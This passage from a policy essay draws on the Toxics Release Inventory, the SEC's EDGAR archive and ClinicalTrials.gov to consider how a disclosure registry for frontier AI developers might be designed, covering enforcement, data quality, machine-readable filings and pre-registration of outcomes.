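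Changes in reported pounds over time can also mislead. A plant that replaces a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a much more toxic one reports fewer pounds but may be more dangerous. EPA's Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators model combines the reported pounds with information on toxicity and exposure. This helps, but the model still relies on the plants' own estimates, and Currie and colleagues note that most of the chemicals these plants emit have never been tested for toxicity.

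A count of AI incidents would have the same weakness. Ten minor failures would look worse than one stolen model unless the registry also recorded how serious each incident was and how many people it affected.

### Penalties, citizens and inspections

EPA can impose civil penalties, including fines, on companies that do not meet their reporting duties. By March 2024 the agency had taken more than 3,500 enforcement actions over the inventory, an average of about a hundred a year since the program began. More than 20,000 facilities report to the inventory.

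Most of this effort went into getting forms filed. Currie and colleagues, citing de Marchi and Hamilton, write that EPA has typically enforced compliance rather than accuracy. The agency can act on forms with serious data problems, but proving that an estimate was unreasonable takes much more work than showing that a form is missing.

Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, studied which facilities failed to file in Minnesota in 1991, where the state had searched for companies that should have reported. Because a regulator sees only the violators it catches, and these may differ from the rest, they estimated three things together: whether the law covered a facility, whether the facility broke it, and whether anyone detected the violation. Signs that a firm was unlikely to know about the rules explained violations better than signs that it had something to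 hide. The violators were mostly small and handled little toxic waste, so their missing reports hardly changed the totals.

That is fairly reassuring for a registry of frontier AI developers, which are few and large and have enough lawyers that they should know the rules. If one of them left something out, ignorance would therefore be an unlikely reason.

The 1986 act also lets private parties sue a company for not filing, but the Supreme Court weakened this right in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). The company had failed to file for years and sent in the overdue forms after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The court held that the group had no standing, because nothing it asked for would repair the harm it had suffered. A company that files its overdue forms before the case begins can therefore usually escape a citizen suit, although EPA can still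 penalize it.

The inventory also helps regulators to enforce other laws. State and local agencies use it to plan for emergencies, draft legislation and monitor toxic waste. Pollution is concentrated enough to make targeting inspections worthwhile. In 1999, 50 of the roughly 21,000 reporting facilities accounted for 31% of all releases. But Snyder warns that an agency that uses the reported rankings to choose where to inspect will probably send some inspectors to the wrong places, because plants below the reporting threshold look clean. The EPA finds some of the missing plants by looking for those that report to other programs but not to the inventory, which it can do only because those other registers exist.

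### The 2006 rule and its reversal

A plant that handles enough of a chemical files one of two forms. Form R gives the quantities released and treated. Form A is a short certification that the plant does not have to report those quantities. In December 2006, EPA raised the limits for Form A so that more plants could use it, saying it wanted to reduce companies' paperwork.

The list of chemicals and industries stayed the same, but companies reported less detail. *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), by GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that the rule could reduce the information available to many communities. *Stolen Inventory*, by EWG, an environmental group that opposed the rule, estimated that the rule would let California companies handle almost 600,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year without telling the public.

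Congress restored the earlier reporting requirements in a spending act in March 2009, more than two years after the rule and after the presidency had changed hands. The rule had shown that an agency can reduce the detail in a public register while the law behind it stays in force and every company stays on the list.

In 2023 EPA adopted a one-time duty for companies to report on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act. In November 2025 it proposed narrowing that duty, again to spare businesses paperwork (EPA, 2025). Meanwhile, the Toxics Release Inventory's own list of PFAS has kept growing.

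For an AI registry, this matters most in deciding what to write into the statute. If the law leaves the required fields to an agency, the next administration can shorten the form. Fields written into the statute are harder to remove, but they also go out of date, and fields about AI would do so much faster than a field for pounds of lead.

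## EDGAR: what changed when company filings went online

EDGAR, the archive of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mainly put existing reports online, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory created a new duty to report. Under the paper system that EDGAR replaced, the reports were legally public but hard to obtain.

### Public documents that few people could read

Companies used to send the SEC paper copies of their filings, which it kept in reference rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago. According to Gao and Huang's *Informing the Market* (2018), each room typically had one or two copies of a filing, and files often went missing.

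Investors who couldn't visit could pay a data vendor. *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?* (Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng, 2020) quotes prices from a 1992 petition. Mead Data Central charged $125 a month plus $39 an hour, with extra fees for each search and each line of text. A rival charged a dollar a page, so Ford's 1994 annual report would have cost $145 in page charges alone.

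The most valuable filings were notices that someone had bought a large stake in a company, because these could signal a takeover. In the SEC Historical Society's *Fireside Chat* (2006), former SEC staff recalled that 15 to 20 firms kept people in the Washington room full time to spot them and phone clients. The speculator Ivan Boesky paid more than one of these firms and gave a bonus to whichever called first. People fought over documents and tore them, and prosecutors charged an SEC employee with taking gratuities for giving others an early look at the filings.

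### Ten groups and a free website

SEC chairman John Shad wanted an "electric library" of company filings, and the agency ran a pilot with 250 volunteer companies in the mid-1980s. Staff estimated that the full system would cost $30 million, when the agency's budget was a little over $90 million, so they planned to let the contractor sell the filings at regulated prices. Congressman John Dingell objected that this would bypass Congress's control of spending and give a private firm a licence over public documents. His hearings delayed the system by years. Under the eventual compromise, public money paid for receiving the filings and for the SEC's own use of them, and private money paid for distribution.

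In February 1993 the SEC published a schedule that divided companies into ten groups, generally with the largest first. The first group had to file electronically from April 1993 and the last from May 1996. By then the requirement covered 16,000 companies and the system had cost about $111 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Orders Companies to Report to 'Edgar'*.

Even then, the SEC planned to offer the public only terminals in the same three reference rooms, and Mead held the exclusive right to distribute the data. Carl Malamud, who ran a small nonprofit called the Internet Multicasting Service, worked with New York University to get around this. *The EDGAR Project*, by Ginsburg, Kambil and Eisner, describes how the team used a National Science Foundation grant to buy the filings from Mead on tape, a day late. From January 17, 1994, anyone with an internet connection could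 read them for free.

The service had distributed more than three million documents by autumn 1995, but its funding was temporary. Jack Katz, a former SEC secretary, recalled that the agency created its own website largely because it recognized that it had to take over. The SEC site opened on September 28, 1995, while information-industry lobbyists were trying to stop it. Malamud answered them in an appeal that Langston (1995) forwarded as *SEC Edgar Database May Not Last*. He argued that vendors could still sell real-time access, historical databases and analysis, and that day-old raw data did not threaten them. The SEC kept a 24-hour delay for several years, partly to protect the vendors, and dropped it by early 2002.

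Some filings stayed off the internet for much longer. Company insiders didn't have to report their share dealings electronically until 2003. Levy (2026), in *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure*, studies filings that the SEC kept accepting on paper and finds that the usual assumption that prices adjust once a document is on file doesn't hold for them.

The SEC can also narrow what EDGAR accepts. According to Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC Slammed the Door on Small Investors* (2026), in January 2026 the agency stopped investors with less than $5 million in shares from using EDGAR to send certain letters to fellow shareholders, often about climate policy or board accountability. A shareholder group opened a rival site, so readers who want all the letters now have to look in two places. The new site collected 63 filings in less than a week, while EDGAR had received 39 such letters since the start of the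 year.

### Separating the archive from the duty

Economists could study a staggered rollout, because the ten groups of companies went online on different dates. In an invented example, analysts' forecasts of annual earnings are wrong by an average of 10 cents a share for group A and 12 cents for group B. Group A's filings go online in January, while group B's stay on paper for another year.

| | Average error before | Average error a year later | Change |
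|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (online) | 10 cents | 7 cents | −3 cents |
| Group B (still on paper) | 12 cents | 11 cents | −1 cent |

Group B's change captures whatever affected everyone that year, such as a calmer economy. The estimated effect of going online is the difference between the two changes:

(7 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −2 cents

Both groups had to file the same reports throughout, so the duty to disclose can't explain the 2 cents. The Toxics Release Inventory allowed no such comparison for releases.

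The calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not hold here, since large companies went first and may fare differently from small ones. It is also unclear how the SEC chose the groups. An SEC economist told Chang and colleagues that the agency had assigned companies at random after allowing for size. *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2020) quotes a later version of Chang and colleagues' paper, which cites the same economist as saying that size alone decided the groups. Gao and Huang filed a Freedom of Information Act request, but the SEC found no records.

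Researchers deal with this by matching companies of similar size, or by letting each group follow its own trend. They also check that the groups followed similar trends before the filings went online. The last few groups are the hardest to study, because by then almost no companies were left offline to compare them with.

### Individual investors and analysts

Gao and Huang studied 5,212 listed companies and the trades of 77,795 households at one discount broker. For each company, they calculated these households' purchases minus sales in the 20 trading days after an earnings announcement, when the full report usually comes out. They then checked whether the company's shares went on to outperform those of similar companies.

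Before EDGAR, the households' purchases barely predicted later returns. After a company's filings went online, heavy buying (one standard deviation above average) predicted three-month returns about 1.1 percentage points higher than the same amount of buying had before. Most of the improvement came from households that had traded over the internet, which made up about 12% of the sample. But the gap between them and other households was statistically significant only for returns over 12 and 18 months.

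The improvement was strongest for small companies that no analyst covered, and weaker where institutions held many of the shares. Gao and Huang think the households gained mainly at the expense of other individuals with less internet access. About a quarter of the households lived in California, where people went online early, so the average American investor in 1995 probably gained less.

Brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because analysts want to stay on good terms with the companies they cover. Chang and colleagues compared 2,158 companies whose filings had just gone online with 2,158 similar companies whose filings were not yet online. Optimism in forecasts of next-quarter earnings fell by about half, and the average error fell by 24%.

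Chang and colleagues conclude that analysts became more careful because investors could now check their work. Analysts at large brokers, which could probably already afford data feeds, changed at least as much as those at small ones. This suggests that the change didn't come simply from analysts having better information themselves. The changes were bigger among star analysts, who had more reputation to lose, and at brokers with many retail customers, who had previously found it hardest to check a forecast.

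Companies in the first four groups had been filing electronically for up to nine months before the free website opened. Analysts' forecasts changed only when the public could read the filings online, not when electronic filing began. This is probably the rollout's most useful finding for an AI registry. California's rules on incident reports create something like the earlier stage, in which the government has the documents but outsiders can't read them.

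Chang and colleagues found no sign that the companies behaved differently. Profitability, signs of earnings manipulation and the rate of later corrections to the accounts all stayed about the same. The archive made the people who commented on companies more honest, which is a weaker result than improving the companies' own conduct.

Analysts' forecasts became more sober, but their buy and sell recommendations became more favourable, by roughly one step (such as from "hold" to "buy") for one company in ten. Anyone can compare a forecast with the eventual earnings, but it is much harder to prove a recommendation wrong. Analysts may therefore have moved their flattery from forecasts to recommendations, much as some factories responded to the toxics register by sending waste off site.

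The two studies disagree about whether analyst coverage rose or fell. Gao and Huang found that the average company gained 0.22 analysts, from a base of about 2.5, and that share prices responded more to analysts' revisions. Chang and colleagues found a 7% drop in coverage and a smaller price response, though they can reproduce the rise in coverage if they stop matching companies by size and use the SEC's preliminary dates. Gao and Huang report that their results survive both a matched sample and corrected dates, so the disagreement is unresolved. Both studies find that forecasts became more accurate.

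### Investment and what managers learn from prices

Giving investors easier access to information could also lower companies' cost of raising money. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with 3,020 companies, leaving out banks, utilities and very small firms. After a company's filings went online, its investment in plant and equipment rose by about 10%. Its estimated cost of raising money from shareholders fell by about 0.2 percentage points, and it issued more shares.

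These gains went to "value" firms, whose share price is low relative to the assets on their books. Filings mostly describe what a company already owns, so they help investors more with a railway than with a young software business whose value lies in products it hasn't made yet.

The archive seems to have had a drawback for the second kind of company. Managers can learn from their company's share price, because investors sometimes know things about competitors or customers that managers don't. In one case that Goldstein and colleagues cite, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange dropped its interest in buying eBay after its own shares fell by 10.5% on the news.

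Such signals depend on investors doing expensive research. Once everybody has the filings for free, a professional who used to profit from seeing them early has less to gain from that research and may stop doing it. NBER's *Modern InfoTech and the Democratization of Security Filings* describes the resulting price movements as based on less precise analysis by more people.

Goldstein and colleagues measured this by how much a company's investment rose with its Q, roughly its market value divided by the value of its assets. Before EDGAR, when a company's Q rose by one, its quarterly investment rose by about 1.9 percentage points as a share of its plant and equipment. Afterwards it rose by about 1.5 points, roughly a fifth less. The drop was concentrated in growth firms, where institutional ownership also fell. Profitability and sales growth improved among value firms but worsened among the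 firms with the highest growth prospects.

This part of the evidence is fragile. Goldstein and colleagues no longer find a weaker link between investment and share prices when they let the link drift over time for each company, though they suspect that this test is too demanding for the data. The mechanism probably wouldn't carry over well to AI registries, because many of the outsiders who test AI models work for governments or nonprofits and don't rely on trading profits to pay for their research.

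Other researchers disagree about how the same rollout affected share-price crashes. Ni, Wang and Yin (2021) found that crashes became more likely, which they put down to managers holding back bad news when more investors relied on their filings. Another team, which Chang and colleagues cite, found that crashes became less likely.

Goldstein and colleagues list about ten other papers on the same event. When so many researchers test different outcomes on the same few dates, some will find significant effects by chance. The findings on analysts are more convincing than most, because Chang and colleagues predicted which analysts would change most and the data matched their prediction. I would put much less weight on the exact size of the rise in investment.

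### Who reads the archive

Loughran and McDonald found from the SEC's server logs that few people request annual reports from EDGAR itself. The counts were almost the same for companies with and without publicly traded shares, so shareholders are unlikely to be the only readers.

Individuals made up a fair part of EDGAR's early audience. Gao and Huang found a log from one week in July 1995, when the New York University server received more than 100,000 requests. About a quarter of them came through internet providers such as America Online, which mostly served people at home, and another tenth came from schools and universities.

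The logs are an imperfect count of readers because much of the traffic comes from programs that download filings in bulk, and researchers have to decide which visitors are human. Ryans's *Using the EDGAR log file data set* compares three ways of doing this. The methods agreed on 96% of users, but their counts of human views of a particular annual report could differ by up to 27%.

The logs also omit anyone who reads a filing elsewhere, and Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, mention companies' own investor pages, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg. One download can serve many people. In 1994 a Florida investment club was copying each day's new filings, about ten megabytes, onto an electronic bulletin board for its members.

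Commercial databases passed on the benefit to people who did not use EDGAR themselves. Compustat, which sells standardized company accounts, took a median of 22 working days to add a new filing before EDGAR and 11 with it.

So low direct readership matters less than it seems to, at least for the figures. It matters more for the explanations and footnotes, because intermediaries often fit a company's accounts into fixed categories and sometimes misclassify them. Readers then need the original filing, and sometimes older ones too. *Investor Attention, Textual Style, and Insider Trading Plans* (Baeza, 2022) uses the logs to show that investors turn to a company's earlier filings more when its new annual report is hard to read or negative in tone, especially if the company is small and few analysts follow it. If a rule let companies replace last year's document on their own sites, those readers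 would have no earlier version to consult.

An archive can also make people more careful even if few people read it. An analyst only needs to know that a client or a rival could easily look up the accounts. AI developers might react the same way to a registry that only a few specialists used.

But EDGAR's intermediaries could make money because traders pay for information about thousands of companies. Few people would pay for a database of system cards from a dozen AI developers. The work of reading them would fall mostly to journalists, academics and nonprofits, who would need funding to do it.

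### Software as a reader

From the start, SEC staff wanted computers to read the filings. During the pilot they visited an artificial intelligence laboratory in Chicago to see whether software could pick the figures out of financial statements, but decided the statements were too complicated. They instead asked companies to copy 20 to 25 key figures into a separate schedule.

The schedule failed because it wasn't part of the official filing. Companies took little care over it, the results weren't very usable, and the SEC eventually abandoned it. For the filings themselves, Shad had ruled that the electronic version was the legally binding one. Amy Goodman, who worked on the project, thought nobody would have taken electronic filing seriously otherwise. If an AI registry collects free-text system cards along with a machine-readable form, the form should probably carry the same legal liability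 as the card.

The SEC later required companies to label each figure in their accounts with a standard tag, in a format called XBRL. Companies can invent their own tags when the standard ones don't fit, which makes the accounts more accurate but harder to compare. The early effects were disappointing for small investors, as studies that Gao and Huang cite found that trading costs rose and the volume of small trades fell after companies adopted the format. One plausible reason is that professionals with the right software benefited first.

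Machine reading also gives companies a reason to write differently. Programs that score the tone of a report often count words from published lists of negative terms. A company can avoid those words so that its report scores as more positive, without hiding any fact from a careful human reader. AI developers would have the same incentive with system cards if investors or regulators began to score them automatically.

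A change of vocabulary is less likely to mislead language models, and they can do what the Chicago laboratory couldn't. Zhu used them to compare versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, which are free text with no common fields. The models still make mistakes, so a registry can't rely on them to make up for missing or vague information.

Because the SEC kept the original text of company filings, researchers can use software developed since the 1990s to read a report from that decade as easily as a new one. The University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries* covers annual and quarterly reports from 1993 to 2024 and lists a company number, a filing date and a unique identifier for each submission.

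## EDGAR: faulty filings and how regulators use them

EDGAR stores what companies file, whether or not it is true. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the company and the people who help prepare a filing are responsible for its accuracy, and a staff review doesn't guarantee it. The main deterrent to false filings is securities law, much of which predates EDGAR.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. An officer who willfully signs a false certification can go to prison for up to 20 years. An independent auditor also has to audit the annual accounts, though not the quarterly ones. The SEC can sue over a false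 or misleading filing, and so can investors who lost money because of it.

### Reviews and comment letters

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the SEC to review each company at least once every three years. The SEC's inspector general evaluated these reviews in *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025). Just under 300 employees cover more than 7,400 companies, about 25 each. They met the three-year requirement and completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Most reviews cover only the financial statements and the discussion around them. Staff read the whole report in a limited number of cases, and two of the nine industry offices completed no full reviews in those two years.

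When the staff think that a company could comply better, they send it a comment letter:

1. The letter sets out questions or requests, with the names and phone numbers of the staff who reviewed the filing.
2. The company answers each point in writing. It can explain itself, amend the filing or agree to write something different in a later one.
3. The staff may send further comments on the answer, and the company can ask more senior officials to reconsider.
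4. Once the company has resolved every comment, the staff confirm in writing that the review is over.
5. At least 20 business days later, the SEC publishes the letters and the replies on EDGAR.

Anyone can therefore read what the regulator asked and how the company answered. California's incident reports give the public nothing comparable.

The letters don't always change the filings they concern, because companies can often settle a comment with a good explanation. The letters' effect on later filings is harder to measure. The SEC picks some companies because they look risky, and a company that has just had a bad year may write a better report next time without any letter. Audit Analytics' *Comments Pending* describes a steady decline in the number of letters, which SEC staff attributed partly to their decision to ask only about the most material topics.

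The inspector general's main complaint was that only one of the SEC's nine offices consistently recorded why it had chosen a company for an extra review. By law, the staff must consider six risk factors, such as a volatile share price or a recent correction to the accounts. The staff's guidance covered one of the six and had been in draft since 2017. The program also lost 27 of its 299 employees in 2025, and it has generally completed fewer reviews when it had fewer people.

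A small team could read every system card in full, because it would cover a dozen frontier AI developers rather than 7,400 listed companies. The team would need members who understand evaluations, and its funding would have to continue after a change of government.

### Tax inspectors in the archive

Other agencies can use EDGAR without asking the SEC or the company. *IRS Attention* (Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017) showed that the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does so. The SEC's server logs partly mask visitors' internet addresses, but the researchers could still identify the IRS's downloads from 2004 to 2012, according to the business magazine CFO.

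The IRS used public filings more after a 2006 accounting standard made companies disclose the money they set aside in case the IRS rejected their tax claims, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Double Trouble* (2019) recounts. A later study, *Double trouble?* (2023), found that the IRS was more likely to download a filing that announced a correction to past accounts than any other filing from the same company, and did so sooner. The agency needed such clues because its audit rate for large companies fell by almost 38% between 2010 and 2017. Downloads measure only the agency's attention, so they don't show whether it collected more tax as a result.

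Reporting to a regulator in confidence may also lead companies to disclose more in public. The IRS later began to require companies to file a confidential form, Schedule UTP, listing tax positions that it might challenge. Bozanic and colleagues found that companies then wrote significantly more about tax in their public reports, probably because they had less to lose once the IRS had the details. An AI developer that has to report an incident to a regulator in confidence might likewise become more willing to discuss it in public, although an incident such as the theft of a model is much more embarrassing than a tax position.

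### Errors in the structured data

The requirement to tag the figures in company accounts began in 2009 with the largest companies. In *Does it add up?* (2010), Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues checked the arithmetic in the first tagged filings by 400 large corporations. A quarter of the filings had some totals that did not match the sum of their parts. The main cause was confusion over whether a tag expected a debit or a credit, which can make a cost appear as income.

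Companies may create a custom tag only when no standard one fits. A company that calls its gross profit "gross margin", for example, should still use the standard tag for gross profit. Many ignored this rule. Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014) cites research in which 40% of custom tags meant the same as an existing standard tag. The researcher also found that analysts' forecasts were less accurate for companies with more custom tags, and suspected that some companies were using them to hide bad results.

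Carelessness seems a better explanation in most cases. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) reports that, in a sample of companies that had invented more than half of their tags, 96% were smaller companies, whose accounts should have been simpler to standardize. Of these smaller companies, 64% had used the same three outside firms to prepare their filings, which suggests that the software or service often created the unnecessary tags. The larger companies in the sample generally had good reasons for their invented tags.

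The average share of custom tags has changed little since. It was 20% in 2014, according to Compliance Week, and 17% in 2024, according to XBRL US (2025), the consortium that first developed the standard tags.

Automatic checks have done more to reduce simple errors. A committee of XBRL US wrote rules that catch mistakes such as impossible dates and wrong negative signs, and errors fell 64%, according to CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016). Yet the same committee later found at least one error in 34% of recent filings, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*. Ho's *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw Urges Companies to Improve XBRL Tagging* reports complaints about wrong tags even for basic figures, including revenue, net income and assets.

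Weaker legal safeguards probably explain part of this. NC State's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program* (2009) notes that companies had only limited liability for their first tagged filings. Even after the SEC moved the tags into the report, auditors had to check only the visible text and not the tags, according to CFA Institute's *For the EU, Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021). The SEC had already learned in its 1980s pilot that companies take little care over figures outside the official filing.

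The tags are useful despite their errors. *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?* (Xu, 2024) compared companies that had to put tags inside the report with companies that did not yet have to. The SEC became more likely to send comment letters to the companies that had to, especially when its staff were busiest. Tags also help AI models read annual reports. *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo) describes a study of 5,000 reports in which the models' error rate fell to about 9% when they worked from tagged data.

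An AI developer could easily afford to file structured data. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Helps Enforcement Activities* reports that in 2023 the SEC estimated that a smaller company typically pays $1,500 to $5,000 a year for software or outside help with structured data, and a larger one $5,000 to $30,000. Agreeing on the standard tags would be harder, because accountants had settled most of the categories in company accounts long before 2009, and nobody has done so for AI evaluations.

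### Longer and more repetitive reports

Structured data covers numbers, but most of an annual report is prose. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The number of words in sentences repeated verbatim within the same report rose from 800 to almost 3,300.

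Much of the text was also old. In the median report, 67% of the words were in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report. Sentences with stock phrases that nearly all companies use made up 29%. Reports also became less specific over the same years, with fewer names, dates and figures per thousand words.

To find out why, Dyer and colleagues used a program that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it found, three accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and the "fair value" of assets. Each grew sharply in the year a new rule required companies to discuss it. Companies that a rule hardly applied to often wrote about the topic anyway, in generic and repetitive language.

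Comment letters did not prevent this trend, which remained after the researchers accounted for the number of letters a company and its competitors had received. This is weak evidence against the letters, because the staff often ask companies to add information.

The measures have limits. Repetition may help a reader who opens only one chapter, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding. But the timing of the growth closely matches that of the new rules. Laws that tell AI developers to "describe" their approach to a risk may lead to similar padding, and a fixed question with a short answer would leave less room for it.

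Companies also rarely delete a warning once they have written it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) cites Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies expand their cautionary language when they are more likely to be sued and leave it in place when the risk has passed.

### Small changes between two years' reports

If most of a report repeats last year's, the few sentences that differ may be important. *Lazy Prices* tests this on the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. The researchers compared each report with the company's report for the same period a year earlier and scored their similarity in four ways. The simplest to calculate by hand is

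similarity = words that appear in both texts ÷ words that appear in either text

"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of their six distinct words, which gives a similarity of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" and the first sentence share two of their eight distinct words, which gives 0.25.

Each month they ranked companies by how much their reports had changed and divided them into five equal groups. They then calculated the return from buying the group with the smallest changes and betting against the group with the largest, holding each company for three months. Weighted by company size, this strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month beyond what the usual risk factors explain, or up to 7% a year. Changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies.

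A much larger figure, 1.88 points a month, often appears in accounts of the study. It applies only to changes in the risk factors section, and Cohen and colleagues call their results for separate sections suggestive. Still, the section that companies pad most is also one where changes in wording seem to matter most.

One of their examples is Baxter International, which makes medical products. Its report for 2009, filed in February 2010, mentioned recalls 50% more often than the previous year's report. Baxter had previously warned of possible additional charges over one of its infusion pumps, and it now warned that they could be "substantial". The share price did not react. About two months later, the New York Times reported a regulatory clampdown on such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

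The same was true of companies in general. Share prices hardly moved when a changed report came out, but losses built up over the next six months and did not reverse. Investors seem not to have compared the texts. Reports show earlier years' figures next to the new ones in their tables, but they don't print last year's text beside this year's.

Cohen and colleagues checked this explanation against EDGAR's logs. Where more readers had downloaded both years' reports, prices reacted sooner and later losses were smaller. A one-standard-deviation rise in these downloads weakened the prediction by about 22%, though the result was statistically significant for only two of the four similarity measures. Investors may also have learned from the study, so the profits could well be smaller now.

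The finding matters for a registry whether or not anyone can still trade on it. The researchers could compare the reports only because EDGAR had both years on file for thousands of companies, including some that had since gone bankrupt. Many of the older reports would probably have disappeared from the companies' own websites.

AI system cards would be harder to compare in this way, because successive cards usually describe different models and so should differ. Safety frameworks are closer to annual reports, since a company revises the same document. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of these revisions are often incomplete, so a reader who relied on them could miss a change, as Baxter's shareholders did.

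### Impostors and intruders

EDGAR has also published filings from people who had no right to make them. In May 2015, somebody filed a takeover offer for Avon, the cosmetics company, in the name of an investment firm that didn't exist. Avon's shares rose as much as 20% before the company said it had received no offer. The archive's reputation made the hoax more convincing than a fake press release would have been. Since September 2025, people who submit filings have had to sign in with their own verified accounts instead of codes shared across a company.

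In 2016 hackers broke into the part of EDGAR that accepted test filings, where some companies had put real earnings figures before announcing them. According to charges the SEC brought in 2019, traders used the stolen documents to trade before at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC did not disclose the intrusion until September 2017.

The hackers wanted documents that EDGAR had not yet published. An archive that publishes everything as soon as it arrives has little worth stealing, but an AI registry would probably also hold unredacted audits and incident reports that describe how someone got past a developer's security. It should keep these documents on a separate system or leave them with the agency that investigates incidents.

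### Which safeguards come with the archive

Lawmakers who copied only EDGAR would get some of its safeguards and not others:

| Safeguard | Comes from | What an AI registry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Old filings stay available | Archive | A ban on deleting or overwriting documents |
| Automatic error checks | Archive | Common fields and published rules for them |
| Proof of who is filing | Archive | Verified accounts for named people |
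| Public comment letters | Both | Reviewers with the power to demand answers |
| Signed certification | Securities law | A statute that names the responsible officers |
| Independent audit | Securities law | Qualified auditors and a standard to audit against |
| Liability for false statements | Securities law | Penalties large enough to matter to the company |

California and Illinois have already written some of the legal duties into their AI laws. Executive certification would probably be the easiest missing part to add, because it requires no new profession or agreed method of testing models. An executive who has signed a system card also can't easily claim later that they didn't know what was in it.

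## ClinicalTrials.gov: a public register of medical tests

An executive can truthfully sign a system card that leaves out a test that went badly. For a long time, drug companies could do the same with clinical trials, which test treatments on human volunteers. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine, now gives outsiders a way to notice such omissions.

### Trials that nobody published

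*Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes the drug-trial scandals of the time. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results that showed its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics then accused Merck and Pfizer of holding back evidence that a class of painkillers, including Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease. If a company runs six trials and publishes only the two that favour its drug, a doctor who reads everything published will still get the wrong idea of the drug.

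The register took two decades to reach its present form:

- **1997:** Congress ordered a registry of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. At first it mainly helped patients find trials to join.
- **2000:** The National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov.
- **2005:** A committee of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients.
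- **2007:** The FDA Amendments Act required sponsors, the organizations that start and control trials, to post results in the registry.
- **2017:** A regulation settled which trials the 2007 act covers. The first results under it fell due in January 2018.

In the ten years between the last two dates, people read the law in different ways, so sponsors could dispute whether it applied to them, and outsiders could not reliably count how many sponsors had broken it.

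By July 2024 ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies, but US law still exempts most of them from reporting results, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025). The exemptions include observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of a drug in people. Foreign trials are often exempt too. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 trials on the site with missing results that were overdue by international standards, and that US law covered only four of these trials.

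### Registering a test before its results exist

For a trial that the law covers, the process works like this:

1. The sponsor files an entry with the trial's purpose, design, locations and expected completion date. It also names the outcomes it will measure. The primary outcome is the one that will decide whether the treatment worked.
2. The registry dates the entry and publishes it. If the sponsor edits the entry later, the old version stays available.
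3. The sponsor has one year to submit results, counted from the day researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome.
4. Library staff check the submission for quality problems.

The register lets readers spot two problems that used to be invisible: trials that should have results but have none, and switched outcomes, where the published article presents a different main measure from the one registered.

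Switching matters because of chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if luck alone would produce one so extreme less than 5% of the time. If a useless drug is tested on k unrelated outcomes,

chance of at least one significant result = 1 − 0.95^k

If a drug has no effect, a trial that measures one outcome has a 5% chance of a false positive at the usual threshold. With 14 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%, so a company that picks its favourite outcome afterwards has an even chance of reporting a "success". Outcomes in a real trial are usually related, which lowers the figure, but the company is still tempted to pick afterwards. A dated entry in the register removes that temptation by making the company choose its main outcome before it sees the results.

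### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements that a US government institute had funded since 1970. Researchers almost always publish trials this large, whatever the result. The share showing a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell around the time the registry opened, from 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) to two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

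The mechanism is probably the one in the formula above. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those measures as the primary outcome, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked two rival explanations: that new drugs were being compared with stronger treatments, and that drug companies had withdrawn their support. However, about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, and drug companies had contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials.

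They do not claim that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials.

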